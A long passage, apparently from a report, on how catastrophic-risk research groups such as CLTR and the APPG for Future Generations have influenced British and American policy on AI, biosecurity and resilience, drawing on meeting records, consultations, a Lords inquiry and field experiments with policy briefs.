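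The money came later, mostly for other reasons. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Sunak's government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. The institute tracks what AI models can do, employs technical experts and tests models for dangerous behaviour. *Future Proof* had proposed spending £2.3 million a year on roughly the same three things. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States also promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This partly met the proposal on nuclear command but still allowed AI elsewhere in those systems.

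#### The Biological Security Strategy

In biosecurity, the most striking match is the leadership council, which has the same name as the one proposed in *Future Proof*. However, Ord and colleagues cited the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as a possible model. An official who wanted a similar forum for biosecurity could easily have chosen the same name without reading *Future Proof*.

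*Future Proof* proposed a single body responsible for biosecurity in June 2021, but the idea wasn't new. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had recommended a national centre for biosecurity in December 2020, and the government had declined to accept the recommendation in March 2021. Ministers eventually chose a lead minister and a taskforce, which made someone responsible for the subject without creating a new institution. This partly met the request, but a taskforce is easier to disband than a statutory body. The ministerial subcommittee for the 2018 biological security strategy had already been disbanded.

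Policy on DNA screening departed furthest from what Ord and colleagues wanted. They argued that companies should have to check every order for dangerous pathogens, and that Britain should push for regulation if voluntary checks did not reach full coverage. The October 2024 guidance set out how companies should screen orders but did not require them to do so. Someone looking for a dangerous sequence can order from a company that does not check, so screening is much less useful if some companies stay out.

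Two years and much of the pandemic passed between *Future Proof* and this strategy. By then many scientists, officials and parliamentarians wanted better biosecurity, and any of them could have supplied the strategy's main ideas. CLTR's claim to influence is therefore more plausible for particular items, such as the council, than for the decision to adopt a stronger strategy.

#### What CLTR did next

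CLTR kept returning to the same proposals as new opportunities came up. In a February 2022 paper, Ord and colleagues, including Mercer, referred the officials writing the resilience strategy back to the "costed, actionable recommendations" in *Future Proof*. CLTR's *Policy proposals* notes that Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to *Future Proof* and become CLTR's head of AI policy, co-wrote evidence for the government's review of the country's need for computing power. The review gave CLTR another chance to argue for computing resources, its most expensive request.

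*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for British policymakers, came out in August 2023, less than three months before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety. CLTR produced it with CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Working with the national institute gave CLTR a partner that officials already knew.

In 2024 CLTR called for a national system for reporting AI incidents. The government's October 2026 clause on AI agents is a step towards one, but ministers would have wanted to know more about AI accidents after the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of what CLTR had published.

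By November 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) described its work mainly in terms of AI. Its examples of extreme risk were pandemics engineered with AI, important decisions being handed over to AI, threats to democracy from AI, and accidents with AI in critical infrastructure. It put nuclear weapons and extreme climate change outside its current focus. It also described Britain as a potential "national policy test-bed", which helps explain why a group concerned with global risks spends so much time on one government, since other countries can copy a reporting system that works in Britain.

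### A foreign ministry and a food exporter

Finland's foreign ministry was a partner from the start in *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at the Global Priorities Project. The Oxford group's 2014 brief had called for global action without saying who should take it. This time the writers wrote for diplomats and chose subjects they could raise. They recommended international rules for research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), international planning and exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and efforts to build support among governments for reducing existential risk.

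A foreign ministry can put such ideas to other governments, but it cannot adopt them alone. In 2019, Switzerland and other countries brought the UN Environment Assembly a proposal to assess the governance of geoengineering, but Switzerland withdrew it after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. The Finnish partnership gave the researchers a specific reader to address instead of a general "we", but the decisions they wanted still depended on dozens of governments.

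In 2023 Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group, worked with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, an American non-profit, on how Argentina could feed people after a sudden loss of sunlight. A nuclear war, huge volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could put enough soot or dust into the atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world. Argentina normally produces far more food than its people need, so its government could prepare by working out which crops would still grow, how much animal feed people could eat instead and how to keep exports moving.

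This request is easier to assign than a call to prevent nuclear war, since agriculture and civil protection officials already plan for drought. A plan for lost harvests would also help in a bad farming year, which is the kind of ordinary benefit Seth Baum looks for. But Javier Milei became president in December 2023 and cut the ministries from 18 to 9. Reorganisation on that scale can undo months of contact with officials, as DSIT's abolition did on a smaller scale in Britain.

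### Experts who join the government

A group can help one of its own experts become the official who handles a subject, instead of sending that official a paper. *Future Proof* openly recommended this. Its proposed £1.5 million scheme to place AI specialists in Parliament and the civil service was modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that puts technologists in congressional offices. Ord and colleagues also wanted a fund to help public agencies pay technical experts, and AI training for existing civil servants modelled on the Treasury's scholarships in economics.

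Some experts join the civil service as ordinary employees. Others come on secondment, where their employer lends them to a ministry for a fixed period, or on fellowships that a charity or donor pays for. Several contributors to *Future Proof* later worked inside government. Markus Anderljung, then at an Oxford research centre on AI governance, went on secondment to the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung, who advised OpenAI and sat on CLTR's board in 2021, became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer made her his AI adviser in 2025. An expert in such a post can defend an idea at every stage of a submission, including in meetings that no outsider attends.

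In 2023 Politico investigated these networks in Britain and the United States. In September it reported that people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, had become influential in Sunak's AI policy, partly through the new taskforce and the organisations it worked with. A month later it described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

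Critics said that donors had in effect bought a say over which problems governments worked on, and that concern about extinction was displacing work on discrimination, surveillance and the market power of large companies. They also pointed to the industry links of the funder, Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and said that a licensing system for advanced AI might protect established companies from new competitors.

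Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their opinions on AI and that the host offices, not Horizon, directed their work. Open Philanthropy said that Horizon ran the programme independently. The programme also had a precedent, since the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973.

These replies address the charge that donors gave fellows orders. A more worrying possibility is that a programme recruits mainly from circles where people already agree about AI, so donors don't need to instruct anyone. A congressional office with no AI specialist may then hear only one view, from a capable person who sincerely holds it. Horizon could answer this concern better by publishing what its applicants and fellows thought the main risks were when they applied. CLTR is fairly open about its influences, and lists some ideas from effective altruism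 among them.

Companies also lend staff to ministries. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) examined secondments, meetings and hospitality in six British economic departments between January 2019 and June 2024. The campaign group complained that it was still far too hard to find out who was influencing decisions, and that ministers had ignored experts' recommendations for fairer access. A rule requiring departments to publish each secondee's employer, funder and duties would apply equally to a bank, an AI company and an effective altruist charity.

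The scheme in *Future Proof* would have gone further because the government would have paid for it. Fellows would not have depended on donors for their salaries, but there would still have been a shortage of candidates. In 2021 few people in Britain had studied the risks of advanced AI in depth, and many of them worked at the institutes that wrote *Future Proof*.

### Who gets a meeting with a minister

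The most detailed count of AI-related meetings comes from lgonza and a co-author, allies of ControlAI who disclose their ties to its campaign. They went through government records for the five quarters from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings across all departments, including 314 at DSIT (about five a week). At DSIT they counted 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting across all departments and none at DSIT, although it briefed the Prime Minister's office.

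These figures are not quite consistent. A ratio of 8.7 to 1 with 28 non-industry voices implies about 244 industry ones. That leaves some 42 of the 314 DSIT meetings in neither group, unless the count includes several organisations at one meeting as separate voices. The figure of 530 also appears in a column for industry and other supporters of AI, so it is unclear whether the total includes AI's critics.

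DSIT's published records confirm that AI companies had frequent access, but they also show how much a count of meetings depends on the counting rules. DSIT (2025) lists Kyle's October 2024 meetings with the drug company Eli Lilly on obesity medicines, Uber on AI adoption, and the former minister Francis Maude on government computer systems. Only the Uber meeting is plainly about AI. In January 2025, DSIT recorded Anthropic, AMD, Microsoft and Google on separate lines, all as part of one series of talks about the government's AI plan, which a researcher could count once or several times. According to DSIT, a meeting with the drug company Merck in April covered medicine prices, clinical trials and AI, so a researcher could reasonably include or exclude it.

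Companies that meet ministers about AI have differing views on it. In October 2025 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, met Universal Music Group to discuss AI and copyright (DSIT, 2026). Music companies had been fighting AI developers over the use of their recordings, so a two-way split between industry and everyone else would put Universal in the same group as Google.

Academics and charities are also hard to classify. Spotlight on Corruption identified academic bodies partly by searching for words such as "university", "college" and "school", and took its list of think tanks from the media group openDemocracy (*Levelling the playing field Appendices*, 2025). Another researcher could sort the same meetings by who funds each organisation and get a different ratio.

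Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*, an independent count, reports that ministers and senior civil servants met technology executives and lobbyists about six times a week in the Labour government's first six months, from July to December 2024. This count covers all technology subjects and includes officials, and only three of its months overlap with the count by lgonza and the co-author, so it can't confirm their figure of 8.7. It does make the general imbalance hard to dismiss as an invention of ControlAI's allies. Baroness Jones, a minister, told the Lords that the claim that the government listened only to big technology companies was "as unfair as it is unfounded". Even if she is right, the companies could still have far more meetings than anyone else.

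Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet these companies, which build data centres, employ people and sell software that the government uses. lgonza and a co-author accept that the meetings alone do not show undue influence. But a minister who hears from Google 37 times will understand Google's difficulties with a proposed rule much better than a charity's reasons for wanting it.

Officials' diaries look more mixed. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reports that DSIT officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company, and that one official flew out for a dinner and a "strategic dialogue", which cost over £6,000. But academics also appear regularly in the records. In March 2025 a senior official met the University of York to discuss how its centre on the safety of autonomous systems could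 complement the AI Security Institute, according to DSIT. In late 2025 Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, met Imperial College about using models that combine epidemics and economics (DSIT, 2026). For a research group without Google's standing, a first meeting with a senior official is more realistic than one with a minister.

Even these records leave out the people who matter most to a submission. Departments do not publish the meetings of the middle-ranking officials who write the first draft, and lgonza and the co-author found no data on meetings with special advisers. A think tank or a technology company could meet those officials every week and hardly appear in the records.

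## Consultations and parliamentary inquiries

Anyone can respond to a government consultation (a formal invitation to comment on a proposal) or send evidence to a parliamentary committee, including groups that can't get a meeting with an official. Unlike private meetings, both usually leave a public record. Researchers can use it to compare what a group asked for with what the government later did, although a match does not prove that the group caused the government's action.

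### Who sets the questions and who reads the replies

In a British consultation, the department in charge of the policy writes the questions. It usually asks how to do something ministers already want to do, so a reply that rejects the whole aim gives officials little they can use. Its policy team reads the replies, or pays a contractor to read them if there are thousands. They sort the comments by theme, count how many people made each point and write a summary for ministers.

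In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the public for evidence to inform its planned resilience strategy. Its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) lists the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Japan as the countries that respondents most often thought Britain could learn from. A count like this gives a passing mention of Japan the same weight as a detailed study of its earthquake planning.

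British courts expect a department to consult while its plans can still change, to give people enough information and time, and to consider the replies conscientiously. In 2007 Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government had consulted unlawfully on new nuclear power stations. Ministers consulted again, and in 2008 they approved new stations anyway. A legal challenge can therefore delay a decision and force officials to explain it better, but it cannot make them agree with the replies.

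A consultation response can change most at an early stage. When officials call for evidence before drafting a policy, respondents can still raise subjects the officials had not considered. By the time officials consult on a draft, other departments have usually agreed to its main points, and respondents mostly win changes to definitions, deadlines and exemptions. Suggesting ideas before officials write the consultation questions is better still, but only groups already in touch with those officials know when to do so.

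American agencies have a stricter duty when they make regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. The final rule also has to follow logically from the proposal, so an agency that receives a better but very different idea may have to publish a new proposal. These duties do not apply when an agency requests comments only to gather ideas, so it does not have to answer the ones it receives.

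In a select committee inquiry, the parliamentarians on the committee set the questions and its staff read the submissions. The staff also suggest witnesses and help the chair draft a report, which the members amend in private. Until the members agree the report, a submission can influence whom they invite, what they ask and which facts they quote. Researchers can then try to influence the government's response, which officials in the relevant department draft. By convention, the government responds to a Lords committee within two months. It has to address the recommendations but may reject them all.

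### How a student project helped to create a Lords committee

Cambridge students set up the all-party parliamentary group (APPG) for future generations in October 2017, with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An academic paper had recommended such a group as a first step towards cross-party support. Students and volunteers ran it until March 2019. By then it had 23 members, but few parliamentarians came to its roughly quarterly events.

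Charitable grants then paid for the equivalent of one full-time employee. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, worked four days a week and Caroline Baylon, who had worked on defence and foresight, worked one. The APPG for Future Generations put the cost of the 15 months to May 2020 at £38,000, or about £80,000 at the salaries Hilton and Baylon could have earned elsewhere. They recruited members by writing to parliamentarians who had attended the group's events or relevant debates. Membership reached 75 in April 2020 and 100 in January 2021.

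The staff spent about a quarter of their time in those 15 months on a campaign by Lord Bird, the group's co-chair, for a law to protect future generations. The bill would have created a commissioner and made the government assess how its policies affected people not yet born. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood, and no version has become law.

The group succeeded with a smaller request. Every year the House of Lords sets up a few temporary committees, each to study one subject for about a year, and members can propose subjects. Lord Rees, the astronomer who co-founded CSER, proposed an inquiry into how Britain prepares for risks, and 16 other members of the group supported him. The House agreed in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, and appointed the committee in October.

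The pandemic made this inquiry much easier to justify. According to the APPG for Future Generations, nobody else was asking for an investigation of risk management in general, as opposed to pandemics. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and the peers choosing subjects that spring might have thought of preparedness themselves. Still, the group had a credible sponsor and a clear proposal when the House was choosing.

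Rees, who had sponsored the inquiry, also joined the committee, which gave him a say in the inquiry's questions and conclusions. Most groups that submit evidence have nobody in that position. In the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" the report.

### From evidence to report

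The committee heard its first witnesses on 25 November 2020, four weeks before it published its call for written evidence. Members started with central government and former chief scientific advisers, then turned to case studies, including AI and biological security. They had therefore chosen some of their main subjects before any submissions arrived.

Researchers on catastrophic risk also gave evidence in person. Piers Millett, who had worked on biosecurity at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told the House of Lords committee that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease killing millions. He also said that carrying out the existing Biological Security Strategy would close many of the gaps. The committee's report quotes him on this just before recommending that the government renew and implement the strategy. The government accepted the recommendation,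 but in March 2021, almost nine months before the report came out, it had already promised to refresh the strategy.

Citations are the easiest sign of a submission's influence to find. Resilience First (2021), for example, reported that the committee had cited its submission in paragraph 51. This shows that somebody read the submission and found something useful in it. But a committee member might also draw on a submission to question a witness without the report ever mentioning it, so citation counts can understate influence as well as overstate it.

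The committee also influenced officials before it published anything. In June 2021 members read a restricted version of the National Security Risk Assessment. They privately discussed how to amend it with two successive ministers. The Cabinet Office was reviewing its method at the time and says it worked closely with the committee on the review.

The report came out on 3 December 2021, and the government replied on 17 March 2022, about six weeks late by the usual convention. It accepted some of the 30 recommendations outright, but replied to at least 14 that it "agrees with the principle". It used this phrase for very different commitments, from a pandemic plan that officials were already writing to a public brochure on emergencies that it promised only to consider.

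### The longer time horizon

Before the inquiry, officials estimated how likely each risk was to occur within two years. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat that compiled the assessment, defended the two-year period at the start of the inquiry. He said a shorter period let officials describe a risk in more detail, while a longer one made the risk's direction more uncertain.

In a paper for CSER, extracts of which Ord attached to his own evidence, Hilton and Baylon had argued that the assessment left out unlikely and emerging risks and relied too much on recent events. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute made a related point about the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how quickly an unlikely event can become likely. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that a two-year outlook gave "the wrong answer".

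The House of Lords committee recommended assessing risks over a five-year period, with annual updates. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most serious risks. The government agreed to assess risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate. It kept a two-year period for malicious risks such as terrorism, because it considered longer estimates too uncertain, and promised a separate method for chronic risks. It did not adopt the 15-year assessment.

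Officials have since made the change. The public risk registers of 2023 and 2025 give the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years and of malicious attacks over two. In July 2025 the government also published its first Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 slow-moving problems, including climate change and antibiotic resistance.

This is a real change in practice, but it does less to raise the ranking of catastrophic risks than it might appear. Any rare risk with a constant yearly probability is about two and a half times as likely to occur within five years as within two, so the ranking of such risks stays the same. A longer period changes the ranking only if some risks are growing faster than others. The deliberate release of an engineered pathogen may be one of the faster-growing risks, but it is still assessed over two years because it is malicious.

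Some dangers also fit neither document. A huge volcanic eruption is too sudden to count as chronic, and the chance of one within five years is tiny. The committee's 15-year assessment was meant for such events, though even 15 years is short for something that happens once in several centuries.

The committee may not have caused the change. According to the *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021), Cabinet Office staff promised in a November 2020 email to review the method, a month before the committee asked for written evidence. The staff had already engaged with Hilton and Baylon's paper. The government announced a review in March 2021 and later commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to help.

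The deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the March policy paper, which is better evidence of influence than most submissions produce. Hilton and Brian still thought the review might well have happened without Hilton, because officials had agreed so readily that they may already have been planning it. The committee's recommendation probably added detail and pressure to work officials had already begun.

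Brian and Hilton are less reliable on attendance at the paper's launch in February 2021. They first say more than 32 parliamentarians attended, but their later breakdown lists 23 parliamentarians and nine civil servants and parliamentary staff, a total of 32 people.

### The missing "three lines of defence"

In January 2021 the committee received Toby Ord's proposal for three separate layers of risk management. Other witnesses wanted something similar. The former cabinet minister Oliver Letwin called for an independent body with legal powers, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter wanted one that would hold ministers to account every year.

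The House of Lords committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a chief risk officer, that would set preparedness standards and then audit departments against them. Ord had proposed separate bodies for holding departments to account and for independent auditing, so that nobody would check their own work. The committee also left out his eight departmental units and kept the National Security Risk Assessment in the Cabinet Office, although Ord wanted to transfer it to the new senior official he proposed.

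The committee's office is therefore at least as close to what several witnesses wanted as to Ord's model. Even the title "chief risk officer" is a weak sign of Ord's influence, because it did not appear in his evidence to the committee and banks and insurers had used it for years.

In its reply, the Cabinet Office promised only "further consideration" of the office and the chief risk officer once an internal review and the public inquiry into Covid-19 had finished. It warned that a new body might make the departments that manage risks feel less accountable for them. It also pointed to existing work, such as a Treasury centre to improve risk management and plans for a head of the risk management profession.

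In December 2022 the government published its resilience framework and created a head of resilience. Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee, welcomed much of the framework in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. But the head of resilience worked inside the Cabinet Office, which the proposed office would have examined.

The Covid-19 inquiry, which ministers had said they would wait for, published its first report in July 2024. It too recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. The government's Resilience Action Plan, published a year later, did not create one. In a UK Parliament transcript, a speaker tells another committee that there is no chief risk officer, independent resilience institute or "three lines" model.

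Officials could extend the time horizon by changing a method they already controlled. Creating the office would have required ministers to pay for a body whose job was to criticise them in public, and departments to accept an auditor. The government could also adopt the longer horizon in part, whereas an auditor would lose most of its purpose if it reported to the people it audited.

A government can change a recommendation after accepting it. The government accepted a yearly parliamentary debate on the risk assessment, but in the 2022 framework it promised an annual statement by a minister instead. Members can question the minister after a statement, but they have less time than in a debate, and the minister chooses what to announce.

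In *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013), Meghan Benton and Meg Russell studied seven House of Commons committees and found that governments accepted about 40 per cent of recommendations and carried out a similar share. Governments were more willing to make small changes than large ones. The APPG for Future Generations gave its donors the 40 per cent figure to show what a committee could achieve, but governments are also more likely to have made small changes anyway.

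### What became of the group

The group did not have enough money to keep the people who did this work. Hilton tried and failed to raise money to expand, and in February 2021 he took another job and cut his time on the group to one day a week. Natasha Brian, a junior colleague who had joined in 2020, did much of the daily work until she resigned in March 2022. Baylon then took over, and by the end of the year she was running the secretariat alone.

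The group's subjects changed with its staff. Sam Hilton had concentrated on pandemics and government risk management, while Baylon worked more on defence, scenario planning and Ukraine, where she helped set up a parliamentary group on foresight. Hilton later wrote that some donors may for a while have funded work that did not match their interests, and that he should have warned them more clearly.

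In early 2024 Baylon had a family emergency and went to the United States. There was no money to hire a replacement, so nobody could do the administration that Parliament requires of an APPG, and the group lost its registration in March. Baylon began to rebuild it in mid-2025, and in November it was registered again and holding events.

The group never published its own inquiry into long-term policymaking. It took evidence from former heads of the civil service, former ministers and the economist Angus Deaton, and planned to publish in early 2021. A draft was nearly finished by the end of 2025, but it needed rewriting because much of it was out of date.

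The secretariat estimated that the inquiry took 20 per cent of its time in the 15 months to May 2020 and 10 per cent in the following 13 months, not counting the events. At the group's reported costs, that is a small sum, roughly £14,000. Busy and senior witnesses had also given their time to a report that nobody could read.

The Lords inquiry did not depend on one person in this way. Parliament paid its staff, its members had a deadline, and the government was expected to answer its report. An APPG can hold similar hearings, but it cannot compel witnesses, and ministers can ignore its conclusions. Hilton and Baylon persuaded the Lords to take up risk planning, which put the subject before an institution that could finish the work even if they left.

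Their success in Scotland did not last as well. The group helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party MP, draft a resolution on future generations, which her party's conference passed in November 2020. The party included much of it in its 2021 manifesto, and the Scottish government then planned to appoint a commissioner for future generations. By December 2025, Hilton thought new legislation or a commissioner was still possible but somewhat unlikely. He also described the changes to British risk management as incremental. He had feared everything would fade once he stopped working on it, but found that other organisations were following it up.

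### Submissions to larger consultations

CSER also replied to the 2021 call for evidence on resilience. The resulting framework had three main principles: a shared understanding of risk, more emphasis on prevention, and a role for the whole of society. These principles are too general to trace to any one reply, since CSER, a flood charity, an insurer or a local council could support all of them.

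The researchers might have influenced the call before it opened. Brian and Hilton note that Penny Mordaunt, the minister who launched it, mentioned CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute in her speech, and that its themes resembled those in *Future Proof*. They had no evidence that their own work was the reason, and doubted that it was. If the researchers did influence the questions, this probably mattered more than any answer they submitted.

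In April 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. It received more than 1,400, including one from the Center for AI Safety. Its final report, published in March 2024, cites individual comments in footnotes, so readers can check which ones the agency used, which is harder to do for most British consultations.

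The agency recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems. Groups worried about catastrophe had asked for these, as had researchers and campaigners concerned mainly with discrimination or privacy. Their shared demand made the recommendation more likely, but it also made it harder to tell how much each group had influenced it. The agency could only advise, and ten months after its report a new president took office with different priorities for AI.

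President Trump's administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control and for compulsory off-switches on advanced models. The plan, published that July, includes neither proposal. Its main aim is to help the United States build AI faster than its rivals.

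The plan did include some measures that catastrophic-risk groups wanted: research into understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of powerful models for national security risks, and screening of synthetic DNA orders in federally funded research. However, the previous administration had already introduced DNA screening requirements in 2024, and AI companies had also asked for government testing. The plan does not identify which comments, if any, its measures came from.

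Only a distinctive request can provide useful evidence that a submission influenced policy. If one group had proposed an unusual test with a particular threshold, and the same threshold had then appeared in the plan, coincidence would be unlikely. In most submissions, groups ask for things that many others also want, which is sensible if they aim to change policy but makes their influence harder to prove.

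### Whether comments change rules

Political scientists have studied this question mainly through American regulations, because agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules and nearly 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each comment asked for more or less regulation, then checked whether the final rule was stricter or looser than the proposed one.

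Yackee and Yackee found that agencies tended to move in the direction businesses wanted, but they found no similar effect for other commenters. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments. Their findings contradicted a 1998 study of 11 rules by Marissa Martino Golden, who found that business had no undue influence and that agencies rarely changed the core of a proposal.

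The result does not prove that agencies favour business. Companies may send better information about costs, and an agency would be right to use it. Agencies also write proposals knowing that people will comment on them, as Brian Libgober argued using a mathematical model in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020). A regulator with no sympathy for business might propose a strict rule and then relax it slightly after companies object. A researcher who measured only that change would conclude that business had won, even if the final rule was much stricter than companies wanted.

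Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters later studied the period before public comment, using 90 rules on toxic air pollution (*Rulemaking in the Shade*, 2011). Before the Environmental Protection Agency published its proposals, industry had on average about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. Those groups then commented on only about half of the rules. The number of contacts does not measure influence, but if companies helped shape a proposal before it was published, comparing the proposed and final rules would miss most of what they achieved.

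Sending more comments does not appear to make up for sending them late. *Lost in the Flood?* (2022), by Steven Balla and colleagues, examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns, in which an organisation encourages its supporters to send similar messages. It found that the Environmental Protection Agency responded less to these campaigns than to detailed technical comments. This should favour research groups, which have few supporters but can explain why a threshold is wrong or a test would fail.

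These findings apply only loosely to the submissions on AI. The agencies in these studies had to answer significant objections to a specific draft, and a court could overrule them if they did not. An office collecting ideas for an action plan has no such duty, so even an excellent technical comment may go unanswered.

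## What field experiments show about informing policymakers

Researchers who study comments on regulations can compare a proposed rule with the final one, but they cannot see what the agency would have done if nobody had commented. ControlAI's record has the same problem. Nearly half of the legislators it briefed later supported its campaign, but people who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more interested in the subject than people who don't, and some might have supported the campaign without the briefing.

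A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who receives the information. Suppose a group lists 200 offices and briefs 100 of them, chosen by lot. On average, the briefed and unbriefed offices will be alike in party, seniority and interest in the subject, and in things nobody thought to measure. If many more of the briefed offices later act, the briefing is the likely reason. A standard calculation shows how large a difference chance alone could have produced.

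Economists and political scientists have run field experiments on mayors, legislators, civil servants and aid workers. Most of the experiments dealt with ordinary subjects such as taxes and child nutrition.

### Whom a brief persuades

In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues ran what they believed was the first experiment on a policy brief. They emailed more than 75,000 people, mostly subscribers to newsletters on development research, and 807 signed up. About 60 per cent of these worked for aid organisations or charities and 20 per cent in academia. Most participants therefore read briefs and passed them on, but few had the power to adopt a policy.

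The brief summarised a review of research on whether farming projects improve children's nutrition in poor countries. The review had found little sign that they do, partly because the existing studies were too small to tell. Beynon and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 200. The first group received the three-page brief alone. The second received the brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, an expert and co-author of the review. The third received the same brief and opinion piece, but with the piece credited to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth received a placebo brief on the Millennium Development Goals, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the nutrition brief from the effect of answering a survey about nutrition.

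Compared with the placebo, the brief raised the share of readers who had an opinion about the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the type of project. The largest increase was for bio-fortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients), which few participants knew much about. After reading the brief, people who had started with no opinion rated the evidence for bio-fortification at 1.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong). People who already had an opinion lowered their average rating only from 2.7 to 2.4, though the researchers would have given the evidence a 1. In their journal article on the experiment, *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) concluded that the brief helped some readers form an opinion, but they found no evidence that it changed existing beliefs.

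The tables in the 2012 report complicate this conclusion. One table shows no effect on the average rating, but it prints the same figures for two different outcomes, apparently by mistake. Another shows that each version of the brief lowered the average rating for bio-fortification by roughly half a point. The average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind, because new and more cautious opinions would also have lowered it.

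The readers who had initially believed most strongly in home gardens rated the brief as more convincing than other readers did, even though it contradicted them, and they mostly kept their opinion. García Martínez was therefore right to give little weight to compliments from parliamentarians.

Haddad's name had no measurable effect on readers' beliefs, but it made them more inclined to say they would send the brief to someone else. Both versions with an opinion piece made readers more inclined to say they would tell others about the brief. These effects were about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Only about a fifth of participants had heard of Haddad, so a more famous name might have had a larger effect.

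Only 54 per cent of those who said they would forward the brief reported a week later that they had done so. Taken together, the groups given the nutrition brief reported forwarding it only slightly more often than the placebo group, and the difference could have been due to chance. Only 262 of the 807 participants responded after one week and 233 after three months, too few to tell whether the new opinions had lasted.

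A follow-up article, *Passing on the Hot Potato* (Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues, 2012), concluded that people who read a brief do not simply come to believe it and then act on it. A staffer may forward a page without believing it, or believe it and do nothing. The brief in this trial also had no clear request to act on, because the review's main conclusion was that researchers needed to do more studies. A brief with a specific request might have done better.

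### Mayors who changed a policy

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) measured whether politicians went on to change a policy. The researchers worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that holds a convention for newly elected mayors every four years. Of the 1,818 mayors who attended in 2016, they randomly chose 881 to invite to a session on raising local tax revenue.

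A Brazilian instructor spent half an hour explaining a single idea, sending people letters to remind them to pay their taxes, and then took questions for 15 minutes. She showed a sample letter and went through the results of earlier studies. In one from Peru, a simple reminder had raised payment by 10 per cent, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20 per cent. She avoided jargon, and each mayor received a printed brief.

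Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later without knowing which mayors had been invited. They reached at least one official in 81 per cent of the municipalities. In the group without invitations, 31.7 per cent of municipalities used reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attending the session raised this share by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, and those with a college education were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than the others. Because the mayors who attended already differed from those who stayed away, the researchers compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and divided the difference in outcomes by the share of invited mayors who attended. This method assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. Those mayors later received a link to the brief, which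 could have influenced them, but few clicked on it.

Municipal finance staff reported nearly the same effect as the mayors, so it is unlikely that the mayors were just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. The staff's estimates of how well reminders work had also moved closer to the figure given in the session, which suggests the mayors had passed the information on. However, Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the research findings had persuaded anyone. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation with no studies behind it might have worked as well.

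### How officials weigh evidence

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The officials could then give up tickets for a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to learn what a study had found. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After learning the result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, though roughly a quarter did not change theirs.

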